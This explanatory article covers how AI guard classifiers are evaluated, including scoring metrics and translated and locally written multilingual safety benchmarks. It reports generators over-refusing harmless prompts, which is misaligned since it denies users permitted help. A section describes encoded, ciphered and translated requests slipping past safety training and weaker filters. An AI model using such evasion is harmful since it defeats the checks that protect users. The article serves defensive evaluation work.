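# How guard models are tested on encoded, ciphered and multilingual harmful content

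## Guard models and how their accuracy is measured

A guard model is a classifier that reads what a person sends to a chatbot, or what the chatbot writes back, and labels the text harmful or harmless. Most guard models are general-purpose language models that a developer has trained further (fine-tuned) on labeled examples. The chatbot's own language model is called the generator.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most later guards follow. The guard, built at Meta, receives a numbered list of forbidden kinds of content, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's, the conversation, and the format for its answer. Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories that the text violates. Because a language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, the probability of "unsafe"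 serves as a score between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the guard can choose the score above which a text counts as harmful. The team fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 model on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, all in English. They chose the smallest model mainly to keep running costs low.

A guard can check the prompt before it reaches the generator, the generator's reply, or both. Checking the prompt can stop a harmful request before the generator does any work, but the guard sees only the request. Checking the reply can catch harmful output from a question that looked innocent. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested several guards with Tulu-2, an open chat model. Each guard checked both prompts and replies, and a polite refusal replaced the reply whenever the guard flagged either one. Without a guard, Tulu-2 complied with 79.8% of 2,000 harmful prompts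 written to get past safeguards. The figure fell to 2.4% with the paper's own guard, also called WildGuard, but only to 53.1% with Llama Guard 2. Aegis-Guard Defensive, a strict guard from Nvidia, lowered it to 12.4%, but the system then also refused 16% of 250 harmless prompts, compared with 0.4% with WildGuard.

Generators also refuse requests themselves, which is easy to confuse with the work of a guard. A generator refuses because its developer trained it to decline some requests. A guard is a separate program that only issues labels, and an operator can replace it without changing the generator. Rao and colleagues therefore score separately whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. In their example, a user asks how to kill a Python process, meaning a stuck computer program. A correct answer and a misguided refusal are both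 harmless, so a harm label does not distinguish them. A guard's errors are also not the whole system's errors. Bassani and Sanchez (2025) point out in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* that the generator may still refuse a request that the guard misses.

### The scores

Every guard score in common use starts from four counts. True positives (TP) are harmful items that the guard flags, and false negatives (FN) are harmful items that it lets through. False positives (FP) are harmless items that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items that it lets through. Then:

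- miss rate = FN / (TP + FN)
- false alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that really are harmful
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), which is 1 minus the miss rate
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Most guard benchmarks report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so the score is low if either is low.

On a test of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, one guard model might flag 90 of the harmful prompts and 20 of the harmless ones, while another might flag all 200.

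| | Careful guard | Blanket guard |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 10% | 0% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 100% |
| Precision | 81.8% | 50% |
| Recall | 90% | 100% |
| F1 | 85.7% | 66.7% |
| F1 with the harmless prompts removed | 94.7% | 100% |

Without the harmless half of the test set, false positives are impossible, so precision is 100% for any guard that flags anything, and F1 depends only on recall. The ranking of the two guards reverses, and a program that flags every prompt regardless of content gets a perfect score. One popular set, SimpleSafetyTests, consists of 100 harmful prompts and no harmless ones. In the comparison by Rao and colleagues, Aegis-Guard Defensive has an F1 of 100 on SimpleSafetyTests, but 70.0 on a set of real user prompts that are mostly harmless.

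F1 also depends on the proportion of harmful items in the test set. Suppose the careful guard screens 1,000 prompts, 70 of them harmful, with the same miss rate and false alarm rate as before. It catches 63 of the harmful prompts and raises 186 false alarms, so its precision is about 25% and its F1 falls from 85.7% to about 39%. F1 scores from different test sets are therefore hard to compare.

A guard can also fail in the opposite way, by flagging almost nothing. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran OpenAI's moderation filter on real chat prompts. Of the prompts it flagged, 84.3% were toxic (its precision), but it flagged only 11.7% of the toxic prompts (its recall). Its F1 was 20.6%.

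All of these scores depend on the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. Draw one harmful and one harmless item at random, and compare the scores that the guard gives them:

AUROC = P(harmful item scores higher) + ½ × P(both score the same)

An AUROC of 1 means that every harmful item scores higher than every harmless one, and guessing would give 0.5. The blanket guard also gets 0.5 if it assigns the same score to everything. AUROC does not change with the proportion of harmful items, but it is undefined without harmless ones. (Inan and colleagues report a related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which does change with the proportion.) If an encoding lowers all scores equally, so that they all fall below the operator's threshold, AUROC stays the same because the ranking is unchanged, but the deployed guard flags nothing.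 Miss rate and false alarm rate at a fixed threshold describe the errors a user of the system would encounter.

### Ways of rewriting a sentence

Four kinds of rewriting come up in guard tests. Here they are, applied to one harmless sentence.

| Kind | Example | "Water the plants" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Spanish | Riega las plantas |
| Cipher | Caesar, shift of 3 | Zdwhu wkh sodqwv |
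| Cipher | Caesar, shift of 13 (ROT13) | Jngre gur cynagf |
| Standard encoding | Base64 | V2F0ZXIgdGhlIHBsYW50cw== |
| Standard encoding | Morse code | `.-- .- - . .-. / - .... . / .--. .-.. .- -. - ...` |
| Character substitution | Leetspeak | W4t3r th3 pl4nt5 |
| Character substitution | Cyrillic look-alikes | Wаtеr thе plаnts |

Translation expresses the same meaning in another human language. No mechanical rule can recover the exact English original from a Spanish translation, and two translators may well translate the same text differently. How well a language model handles translated text depends largely on how much text in that language was in its training data.

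A cipher replaces letters using a rule and a key. In a Caesar cipher, the key is the number of places each letter moves along the alphabet. The 25 shifts that change the text form one cipher family because they share the same rule and differ only in the key.

A standard encoding has a fixed public table and no key. Base64, for example, carries arbitrary data through channels that accept only text by turning every three bytes into four characters. Another encoding replaces each letter with its Unicode number, so "Water" becomes 87 97 116 101 114. Neither scheme was designed to hide anything, and examples of both are common on the web.

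Character substitution keeps the sentence legible to a person but changes what the computer receives. Leetspeak replaces letters with similar-looking digits. The last row of the table looks like ordinary English, but each "a" and "e" is a Cyrillic letter with a different code, so software that compares characters matches almost none of the words.

From here on, "encoded text" means text produced by a reversible rule, including ciphers, standard encodings and character substitutions. The literature does not strictly separate these categories. For example, Bassani and Sanchez classify Morse code and Unicode numbers as ciphers.

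### When the generator reads more than the guard

In 2023 researchers noticed that chatbots could read much encoded, ciphered and multilingual text, but that their safety training did not always carry over to it. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) named this problem mismatched generalization in *Jailbroken*. A language model first learns from a huge and varied body of text, which gives it unplanned abilities such as reading Base64. Later safety training uses a much smaller and more uniform collection, so it does not cover some inputs that the model can understand. The model answers these as if it had never been trained to refuse.

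The same paper has evidence that the problem appears as models become more capable. When requests were in Base64, 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were confused or off the subject, compared with none of the larger GPT-4's. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, tested whole conversations in cipher and had people judge whether each of 50 replies per cipher was natural and relevant. GPT-4's replies met this standard 94% of the time for English in a Caesar cipher and 86% of the time for Morse code, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's never did in either. GPT-4 was also less safe than GPT-3.5 Turbo in almost every comparison, because it could understand the requests. Both models are long out of date and the percentages are only of historical interest, but the mechanism does not depend on them.

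Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot recognise a harmful request written in it, so a filter weaker than the generator will miss harmful requests in any encoding that only the generator can read. A guard that checks the generator's replies avoids this problem only if the replies are in plain text, because it can read encoded replies no better than encoded requests.

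Guard models are usually weaker than the models they protect, because every message has to pass through the guard and operators don't want to pay for two large models or make users wait for both. Guards are also getting smaller. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with 0.3 billion parameters, 23 to 90 times smaller than the guards it is compared with. Its average F1 over five sets of prompts is 87.7, while the best of the larger guards reaches 89.4. For ordinary moderation, that is a real saving. But because such a large difference in size barely changes F1 on ordinary prompts, the result also suggests that this score is a poor measure of what else a guard can read.

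Training data matters as well as size. A fairly large guard may be able to decode a cipher and still misclassify the text because its fine-tuning included no labelled examples of that kind. Bassani and Sanchez think this is likely for most of the guards they tested, whose training data derive from one collection of English conversations. A guard that cannot read a text must still label it. If it defaults to "harmless", it misses every encoded attack, and if it defaults to "harmful", it acts like the blanket guard in the example above and gets a perfect score on a test with only harmful items. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found generators that refuse in much the same way in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. They measure this with the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful items minus the rate on harmless items in the same form.

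### What the usual test sets contain

Published guard scores come for the most part from a handful of English test sets.

ToxicChat, by Lin and colleagues, contains 10,166 prompts that real users typed into a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna in the spring of 2023. About 7% are toxic. The team removed the few inputs that were not in English and what they considered noise, and more than 99% of the remaining prompts are in English. This filtering may well have removed any garbled or encoded messages that users sent.

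The OpenAI Moderation set has 1,680 examples labeled with OpenAI's own categories of undesired content. Nvidia's Aegis sets cover a broader range of harms, and the second version allows several labels per item. WildGuardTest, by Rao and colleagues, has 754 harmful and 945 harmless prompts, most of them machine-written. Nearly half are adversarial, meaning that a language model disguised the request using tactics collected from real conversations. In the published examples, these tactics are mostly fiction and role play in readable English.

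Benchmark labels are less reliable than the decimal places in reported scores suggest. Three annotators judged each item of WildGuardTest, and their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful was 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Benchmarks also define harm differently. OpenAI's moderation filter has an F1 of 79.0 on OpenAI's set and 31.9 on Aegis, and part of that gap must come from the difference in definitions. A lead of one or two points on such a benchmark therefore deserves little weight.

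The tests work well for plain English, and good guards score well on them. On 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in plain English, Bassani and Sanchez found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 missed one harmful prompt and raised no false alarms. They warn that results like this can create "an undue sense of confidence" about other kinds of input. Test designers have responded by adding languages, ciphers and substitutions to their benchmarks, and some deliberately keep a few of these out of the guard's training data. But each test covers only the transformations its designers thought to include, and someone trying to get past a guard can choose a different one. A guard's reported accuracy therefore may not predict how it will do on an encoding the designers did not think of.

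## Benchmarks made by translating English harmful prompts

The easiest way to test a guard in another language is to translate an existing test set. Test designers take labeled English prompts, translate each one, and copy its label onto the translation. Researchers call this a parallel design. If a guard then has an F1 of 84 in English and 61 in Thai, the difference comes from the language itself or from translation errors, because both versions have the same topics and the same share of harmful items.

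An early example, *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2024), used Google Translate to translate ToxicChat, the OpenAI Moderation set and Aegis into eight languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. GuardBench, from the same year, combines 40 safety datasets and reduces their various labels to safe and unsafe. Its non-English part consists of about 31,000 of the English prompts translated into German, French, Italian and Spanish with MADLAD-400, an open translation model, and native speakers checked samples of the translations.

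IBM's Granite Guardian models took the top places on GuardBench with scores of 85% and 86%, according to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, although IBM had trained them only on English data. IBM credits the multilingual language model they are built on, which may be right for the languages in GuardBench, all of which use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of text online. But when Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) tested Granite Guardian 3.1 on another translated set in *CultureGuard*, its F1 was 84.2 in English, between 80 and 81.1 in German, French and Spanish, and 60.6 in Thai. GuardBench would not have shown the drop in Thai because it does not include the language.

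### Translating, checking and labelling

Chat models sometimes refuse to translate harmful requests. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, translated seven English test sets into 11 languages with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Earlier trial runs with several translators had produced refusals, broken formatting and conversations with missing messages. In the two sets for which the team counted repairs, 978 of 6,820 translations failed the first automatic checks, and repeated attempts reduced the failures to four. Dropping failed translations leaves each language with a different test, and any refusal that goes undetected adds harmless text labelled "harmful" to the test set.

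Joshi and colleagues chose Google Translate partly because it does not refuse to translate harmful prompts. *CREST* (2025), a paper on another multilingual guard, instructs the translating model not to clean up the text so much that it seems less harmful.

Automatic checks can confirm that a translation exists and has the right format, but they barely test its meaning. Al Sahili and colleagues found that 1.2% of their items were still in English after passing the format checks. Such items would probably raise a guard model's score for the target language. Human checks are usually small. For *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), proofreaders looked at 100 randomly chosen prompts and agreed with about 97% of the translations. A sample of that size would reveal frequent translation errors, but it could easily miss an error confined to one kind of harm.

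The last step is to copy the English prompt's label to its translation, usually without anyone judging the translated text itself. The test therefore depends on the assumption that a harmful English prompt is equally harmful after translation.

### PolyGuardPrompts

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a guard of the same name and a benchmark called PolyGuardPrompts. (A separate dataset, based on safety policies in finance, law and other fields, is also called *PolyGuard*.) The benchmark has about 29,000 prompt-response pairs in 17 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Thai but no low-resource languages. GPT-4o translated each item from WildGuardTest, the English set of about 1,700 items released with the WildGuard guard, then listed possible errors in its translation and revised it. The labels come from the English originals.

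The paper describes the translations as human-verified, but the team checked only 50 items for each of the 16 languages other than English, split between the benchmark and PolyGuard's training data. Three annotators judged each item. The check therefore covered roughly 25 benchmark items per language, or about 1.5% of the total. The average quality score was 81 out of 100, with Japanese lowest at 76.

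Annotators also judged whether the English text and its translation were harmful. They often disagreed, with agreement ranging from 0.33 to 0.48 across languages, where 1 is perfect. But the majority verdict on the English text usually matched the one on the translation, with agreement between the two averaging 0.94 and lowest for Japanese, at 0.76. This is encouraging, although each annotator saw both versions, and someone who has just called the English text harmful is likely to say the same about its translation.

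The best PolyGuard model detects harmful prompts with an average F1 of 87.1 across the 17 languages. Llama Guard 3 scores 68.0, Aegis-Guard Defensive 66.5, DuoGuard 62.6, Llama Guard 2 60.9 and MD-Judge 43.5. PolyGuard's lead is smaller for harmful responses, where it scores 74.1 and Llama Guard 3 scores 65.7. Joshi and colleagues later ran several guards on nine of the languages and reported scores by language. The table shows F1 on prompts for seven of those languages. Nemotron v3 is their multilingual guard, built at Nvidia, and Nemotron V2 is its English-trained predecessor.

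| Guard | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Hindi | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 87.5 | 85.4 | 84.9 | 84.4 | 83.0 | 84.8 | 83.5 |
| Nemotron v3 | 83.9 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 84.2 | 81.1 | 80.2 | 76.6 | 71.5 | 77.4 | 60.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, reasoning off | 84.4 | 78.6 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 69.3 | 71.5 | 44.3 |
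| Llama Guard 3 8B | 76.2 | 69.9 | 67.1 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 63.3 | 61.8 |
| Nemotron V2 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 58.8 | 52.2 | 52.6 | 41.8 | 53.0 |

Five of the six guards score within five points of each other in English, but their scores range from 41.8 to 84.8 in Japanese. No one could have predicted from the English scores alone which guard would fail in Japanese.

### The 5.5% lead and the shared source

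Kumar and colleagues say that PolyGuard outperforms existing guards by 5.5%. They don't show how they calculated this, but it matches PolyGuard-Qwen's average relative lead across three groups of tests over Aegis-Guard Defensive, the rival with the best average score. The lead is about 6% on multilingual safety sets, 4% on a group of mostly toxic-text collections, and 6% on a comparison of English, translated and mixed-language prompts. None of these groups includes PolyGuardPrompts.

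PolyGuard's lead is far larger on PolyGuardPrompts, at 19 points over Llama Guard 3, but there is good reason to discount it. Of the 1.91 million examples in PolyGuard's training data, 1.47 million are machine translations of WildGuardMix's training split, and PolyGuardPrompts is a translation of the test split. The items differ, but they share a style, ways of disguising harmful requests and a standard for what counts as harmful. PolyGuard has learned all of these, while the other models mostly have not.

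Kumar and colleagues trained the same model on the translated data alone, on real multilingual conversations alone, and on both.

| Training data for PolyGuard-Qwen | PolyGuardPrompts | Other multilingual safety sets | Mostly toxic-text sets (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated WildGuardMix | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| Real conversations | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3 |

When trained without the translated data, the model loses about 19 points on PolyGuardPrompts and almost nothing on the other benchmarks. The PolyGuardPrompts figure averages seven scores, including refusal detection and the choice of harm category, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliar labelling conventions. Part may also reflect a real skill in detecting disguised requests, since WildGuardMix contains many of them and the other sets contain fewer. Still, most of PolyGuard's advantage on its own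 benchmark seems to depend on training on the same source. Even the smallest PolyGuard model, with half a billion parameters, beats the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on that benchmark by almost 16 points.

This objection does not apply to the 5.5% claim, which appears to come from other test sets, but the averages behind that claim cover different sets. The toxic-text group contains eight sets, and Kumar and colleagues ran Aegis-Guard Defensive on only six of them. PolyGuard's average also includes its scores on the other two, 97.7 and 90.7. On the six shared sets, Aegis-Guard Defensive averages 78.0 and PolyGuard-Qwen 77.0. Using only those six for the toxic-text group reduces PolyGuard's overall lead to a little under 4%. These sets measure recall on harmful items only, which favours a strict guard like Aegis-Guard Defensive, so the corrected figure may somewhat understate PolyGuard's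 lead, but the lead outside its own benchmark is modest either way.

### Nvidia's multilingual guard

Joshi and colleagues made their training set from Nvidia's English Aegis 2.0 data. A language model first picked out the items tied to a particular country or culture, about a quarter of the total. Another model rewrote these for each target culture, for example by replacing an American identity document with its Indian counterpart. A jury of four language models then labelled the rewritten items, and the team kept only those whose label had not changed. The team translated everything into eight languages with Google Translate. With added adversarial prompts, the dataset has 386,661 samples in nine languages, including English.

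To catch translation errors, the team translated each item back into English and labelled both the original and the back-translation with Nemotron V2. If the labels differed, they discarded the item. The method doesn't require speakers of the other languages, but it can also remove good translations, because translating back into English adds errors. Applying such a filter to a test set may also remove borderline items, whose labels are the most likely to change.

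On the test set made the same way, Nemotron v3's F1 for prompts stays between 84.1 and 86.5 in all nine languages. On PolyGuardPrompts it ranges from 77.3 to 83.9. Averaged over eight tests, Nemotron v3 scores 84.2 and PolyGuard-Qwen 83.1. Two of the eight come from Nvidia's data and two from PolyGuardPrompts, and each guard scores higher than the other on its own developer's tests. On the other four, Nemotron v3 leads by 87.7 to 85.2.

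This comparison is less fair than it looks because it includes few harmless items. Aya Red-teaming, one of the four benchmarks, consists of harmful prompts. Joshi and colleagues publish both F1 and recall for XSafety and MultiJail, and the precision calculated from these is 100% for every guard in every language except English. Guards don't all stop making false alarms when the language changes, so every item is evidently labelled harmful in the non-English versions but not in the English ones. Kumar and colleagues had noted that some prompts in both sets are innocuous. The English and non-English scores on these sets are therefore not comparable, and Nemotron v3's lead outside English shows only that it flags more prompts.

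The team also varied the number of training languages and tested on 17 languages. F1 on PolyGuardPrompts rose from 70.7 with two training languages to 78.6 with four, but only to 79.0 with 12. Safety training in a few languages seems to carry over to others if the underlying model can read them.

### Translating before classifying

A guard can also avoid the problem by translating text into English first. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) identifies the language of a text, translates it into English if necessary, and passes the result to a classifier with 3 billion parameters. Upadhayay and Behzadan adapted an existing translation model, originally made for about 50 languages, to cover 132.

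Upadhayay and Behzadan tested X-Guard on 500 English responses from a model without safety training, which they translated into 132 languages with Google Translate. X-Guard's accuracy is 97.2% on the English originals and 70.4% across the 132 languages. Its classifier receives English text in both cases, so the drop of about 27 points comes from the steps before it. They traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures.

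X-Guard is more accurate than Llama Guard 3 8B in Hindi (85.0% against 72.8%) and Thai (81.0% against 75.0%), but less accurate in French (70.4% against 87.2%) and Spanish (70.8% against 80.6%). A translation component that is poor at French and Spanish would explain this pattern, which is otherwise surprising because those languages have more text. The labels are another weak point, because no person checked them. A panel of language models and a moderation service labelled both the training and test data, so the 97.2% measures how well X-Guard reproduces the panel's verdicts.

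Upadhayay and Behzadan also tested guard models on 100 prompts, half of them harmful, that mixed Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese. X-Guard, which splits such text by language and translates the parts separately, classified 83% of the prompts correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3 8B. Llama Guard 3 officially supports eight languages, but none of these five.

Guard models sometimes do better on mixed-language text than on translated text. When Kumar and colleagues tested PolyGuard-Qwen on an Aegis set, its F1 was 87.9 in English, 83.0 in translation and 85.1 with languages mixed. The mixed score was probably higher than the translated one because some English words remained. On a different set, written specifically to mix languages, MD-Judge fell from 91.2 to 50.0, while Llama Guard 3 stayed at about 80.

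Translating first also changes labels when the classifier is much larger. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), GPT-4o judged replies in lower-resource languages, then judged machine translations of the same replies into English. The two labels agreed in 72.4% to 94.7% of cases. When the researchers added a second translation service for Igbo and Swahili, all three labels agreed in 60.3% to 85.5% of cases. An operator who translates first may therefore get a different verdict by changing translation services.

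### What translation does to harm and its labels

When a translator softens a threat or loses a double meaning, the translated prompt may be harmless but keep the "harmful" label of the English original. The benchmark then counts a miss when a guard correctly passes the prompt. These errors make guards look worse in other languages than they are.

Unnatural phrasing can have the opposite effect. PolyGuard's training data was mainly machine translations, so it may do better on a machine-translated test than on slang from real users. Kumar and colleagues found that removing bad translations from the training data made one version of PolyGuard worse on most test sets. They suspect the errors had made the training data more like the noisy text in those sets.

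A correctly translated prompt can also have the wrong label, because an act that is illegal or offensive in one country may be ordinary in another. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that prompts adapted to local settings exposed failures in generators that did not show up with translated prompts.

Al Sahili and colleagues tried to measure how often translation changes a prompt's label. They gave Gemma 3, Google's general-purpose language model, in its 12-billion-parameter version, 1,213 English safety prompts and their translations into 11 languages, and asked it to judge whether each text was harmful, one at a time. Gemma gave the translation the same label as the English prompt in 92.6% of cases. When it called the English prompt harmful, it called the translation harmless 6.7% of the time. This rate was highest in Persian (8.6%), Bengali (8.5%) and Arabic (8.1%), and lowest in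 Russian (5.2%).

Not all of these changes are translation errors. Gemma's labels matched the datasets' own for only 88.7% of the English prompts, and for 85.2% to 88.4% of the translations. Al Sahili and colleagues treat the drop, at most 3.5 points, as a rough indication of how much translation damaged the prompts. When Gemma was given each translation with its original, it rated 99.6% as keeping their intent or, for mathematics problems, their content. Both results could be right if many translations are faithful but Gemma is less consistent outside English, which would be the kind of classifier weakness a guard test is supposed to find. But a model comparing pairs is also likely to accept translations too readily, and Al Sahili and colleagues do not yet have human judgments to check its ratings.

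Even the higher figure limits how much of a guard's loss translation can explain. Suppose 6.7% of the harmful prompts in a translated set had become harmless, and a perfect guard labelled every text correctly. Scored against the original labels, it would have 93.3% recall, 100% precision and an F1 of 96.5, about 3.5 points below a perfect score. If PolyGuardPrompts has a similar error rate, translation could account for most of PolyGuard-Qwen's losses outside English, but not for Granite Guardian 3.1 losing 24 points in Thai or Nemotron V2 losing 41 in Japanese.

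The objection that translated prompts are odd also arises for tests of generators, and *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) gives three replies. First, 22 of the tested model configurations were least safe in English, whereas odd translations should make models less safe in other languages. Second, odd prompts would affect all models, but the study found differences between model families. Third, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the study's measure of how language affects safety.

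These are good arguments against the idea that strange wording drives the results. The first is less persuasive against the possibility that translation softens the harm, because generators would give fewer harmful answers to milder requests, making English look like the least safe language. A general quality score may also miss the loss of a single word that made a sentence threatening. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, found that some harms survive translation almost intact while others become distorted or disappear, so an average over all categories can hide a large effect in one of them. They consider translated benchmarks a necessary but insufficient first step.

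### The languages with the largest gaps

Thai is most often the weakest language in the guard scores that Joshi and colleagues published in December 2025. They compared eight guard configurations, including Nemotron v3, and five had their lowest prompt score on PolyGuardPrompts in Thai. Seven of the eight scored lowest in Thai on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts that people translated and annotated by hand, so machine translation does not explain those results. PolyGuard-Qwen fell from 91.6 in English to 76.7 in Thai, and Nemotron v3 from 96.2 to 84.0. The exception was Nemotron V2, which fell from 97.3 in English to 24.5 in Arabic. Nemotron v3's largest gap on Nvidia's own adversarial prompts was also in Arabic, at 10 points.

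Generators have other weaknesses. In October 2026, Al Sahili and colleagues reported that Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts in one set when they were in English, but only 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5 7B refused unsafe prompts at similar rates in most languages, but it refused 23.7% of safe prompts in Bengali, compared with 6.4% in English. Both are small models from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. PolyGuardPrompts covers 17 languages and Nvidia's dataset covers nine, but neither includes Turkish or Bengali.

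## Benchmarks written from local speech, culture and law

A test set translated from English covers only the harms in the English original. IndoSafety, an Indonesian test set, has seven categories of harm specific to the country, including regional separatism, supernatural beliefs and misinterpretations of Pancasila, the state philosophy. None of these appears in Llama Guard's categories or in those of MLCommons, an industry consortium whose list PolyGuard uses. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026), a review of 37 benchmarks, gives this example.

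IndoSafety argues that translation also tends to miss informal speech. Generators that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers substantially more often in colloquial Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese. Other test sets cover customs that English benchmarks don't. For BengaliMoralBench, 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items on matters such as how zakat (the alms that Islam requires) differs from voluntary charity.

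In one comparison in the review, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 53% of the prompts in FLAMES, a Chinese test set that includes values such as harmony and benevolence, but to only 1.6% and 3.1% of those in two other Chinese sets. Mustafa and Wu conclude that models which do well on translated prompts may fail when a prompt requires local knowledge. But the FLAMES prompts are also adversarial, while the other two sets use simpler prompts, so adversarial wording, rather than cultural content, may account for much of the gap.

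### The review of 37 benchmarks

Mustafa and Wu scored 37 benchmarks, 27 for safety and ten for general ability, from 0 to 2 on each of nine features. Of the safety benchmarks, seven get full marks for text that comes substantially from native speakers, seven for harm categories derived locally, and 19 for reporting and analysing results in every language. Only AfriHate, with about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, and SGToxicGuard, from Singapore, get full marks on all three. Both score 0 on whether they measure false alarms.

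The count for native text is the least certain of the three. When the second author re-scored 12 benchmarks, the two authors' agreement beyond chance was only 0.21 for this feature, compared with 0.71 for local harm categories. They then tightened the definitions and applied them to all 37 benchmarks. AraSafe still gets only a partial mark for native text, although 110 native Arabic speakers supplied its 12,000 prompts. About two thirds of those speakers came from Egypt, so a benchmark written by native speakers may not represent everyone who speaks the language.

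Few sets use local authors, partly because of the cost. AfriHate needed more than 20 institutions and still has fewer than 200 hate speech items in some languages. The languages with the least text online get the least attention. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, a review of 43 papers by Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), found that 89.7% of the datasets included at least one of the best-resourced languages, while 7.7% included a language with virtually no digital text.

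### Sets that people wrote or rewrote

A cheaper method than writing from scratch is transcreation, in which a person rewrites a text to have a similar effect on local readers, even if the wording changes. For RTP-LX, professionals earned between $19 and $54 an hour to transcreate toxic English prompts into 28 languages. Mustafa and Wu give RTP-LX full marks for cultural adaptation and for involving local communities, but only a partial mark for native text. Unlike most of the sets they reviewed, it also measures false alarms. Gemma 2B, a small general-purpose model, labelled up to 40% of the harmless texts as toxic, while Llama Guard made almost no such errors. Aya Red-teaming, which Krasnodębska and colleagues list among human-written benchmarks, cannot measure false alarms because all of its prompts are harmful.

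The largest gaps between languages come from RabakBench, a test set for Singapore with items in Singlish (the local English-based creole), Tamil, Chinese and Malay. It mixes native text with translated or machine-written text. According to Mustafa and Wu, the guard model WildGuard has an F1 of 78.9 in Singlish and 2.3 in Tamil. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, a commercial filter, falls from 66.5 in Singlish to 0.06 in Chinese. Scores this close to zero mean the guards caught almost none of the harmful items. An operator in Singapore who tested only in Singlish would have missed this, although the same population uses all of these languages. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues argue for natively written tests across Southeast Asia.

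### UbuntuGuard

Most guards have a fixed list of harms, which a local operator can change only by retraining the guard. Some newer guards take a written policy as input with each conversation and classify whether the conversation breaks it. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on African topics.

The benchmark's questions come from a Google project in which 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote questions on sensitive subjects. One question is whether Nigeria needs an awareness programme, given a belief among young smokers that their age protects them from the health risks. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules on how a chatbot should respond in that country. Two other language models then wrote one conversation in which the chatbot followed the rules and another in which it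 broke at least one, and the researchers labelled each conversation according to which kind they had asked the model to write.

UbuntuGuard used Google Translate to translate its rules and conversations from English into the African languages, so its concerns are local but its wording is machine-translated. Native speakers of four of the languages checked 20 translations each, and the team used their judgments to set a minimum for an automatic quality score. This filter cut the Igbo test set from 388 items to 98 and the Nyanja set from 144 to 39, and led the team to drop an eleventh language, Tumbuka. The final test has 2,307 items in ten languages.

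The table shows F1 for the eight guards. The last three take the policy as input, while the others have fixed categories. UbuntuGuard calls Nemotron v3 "CultureGuard", after the paper that introduced it.

| Guard | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
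| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Nemotron v3 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

Several fixed-category guards score low on UbuntuGuard even in English, so language can't be the cause of those scores. UbuntuGuard tests whether a guard detects policy violations, while these guards check for fixed categories of harm. For example, a chatbot that omits a warning the policy requires has broken the policy, but it may have written nothing that Llama Guard 3 counts as harmful.

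The African-language scores are also worse than they appear. Each question produced one acceptable conversation and one violation, so if the filtering left the two kinds balanced, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 67. Nemotron v3 gets the same score when everything is in an African language, and PolyGuard and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard score lower.

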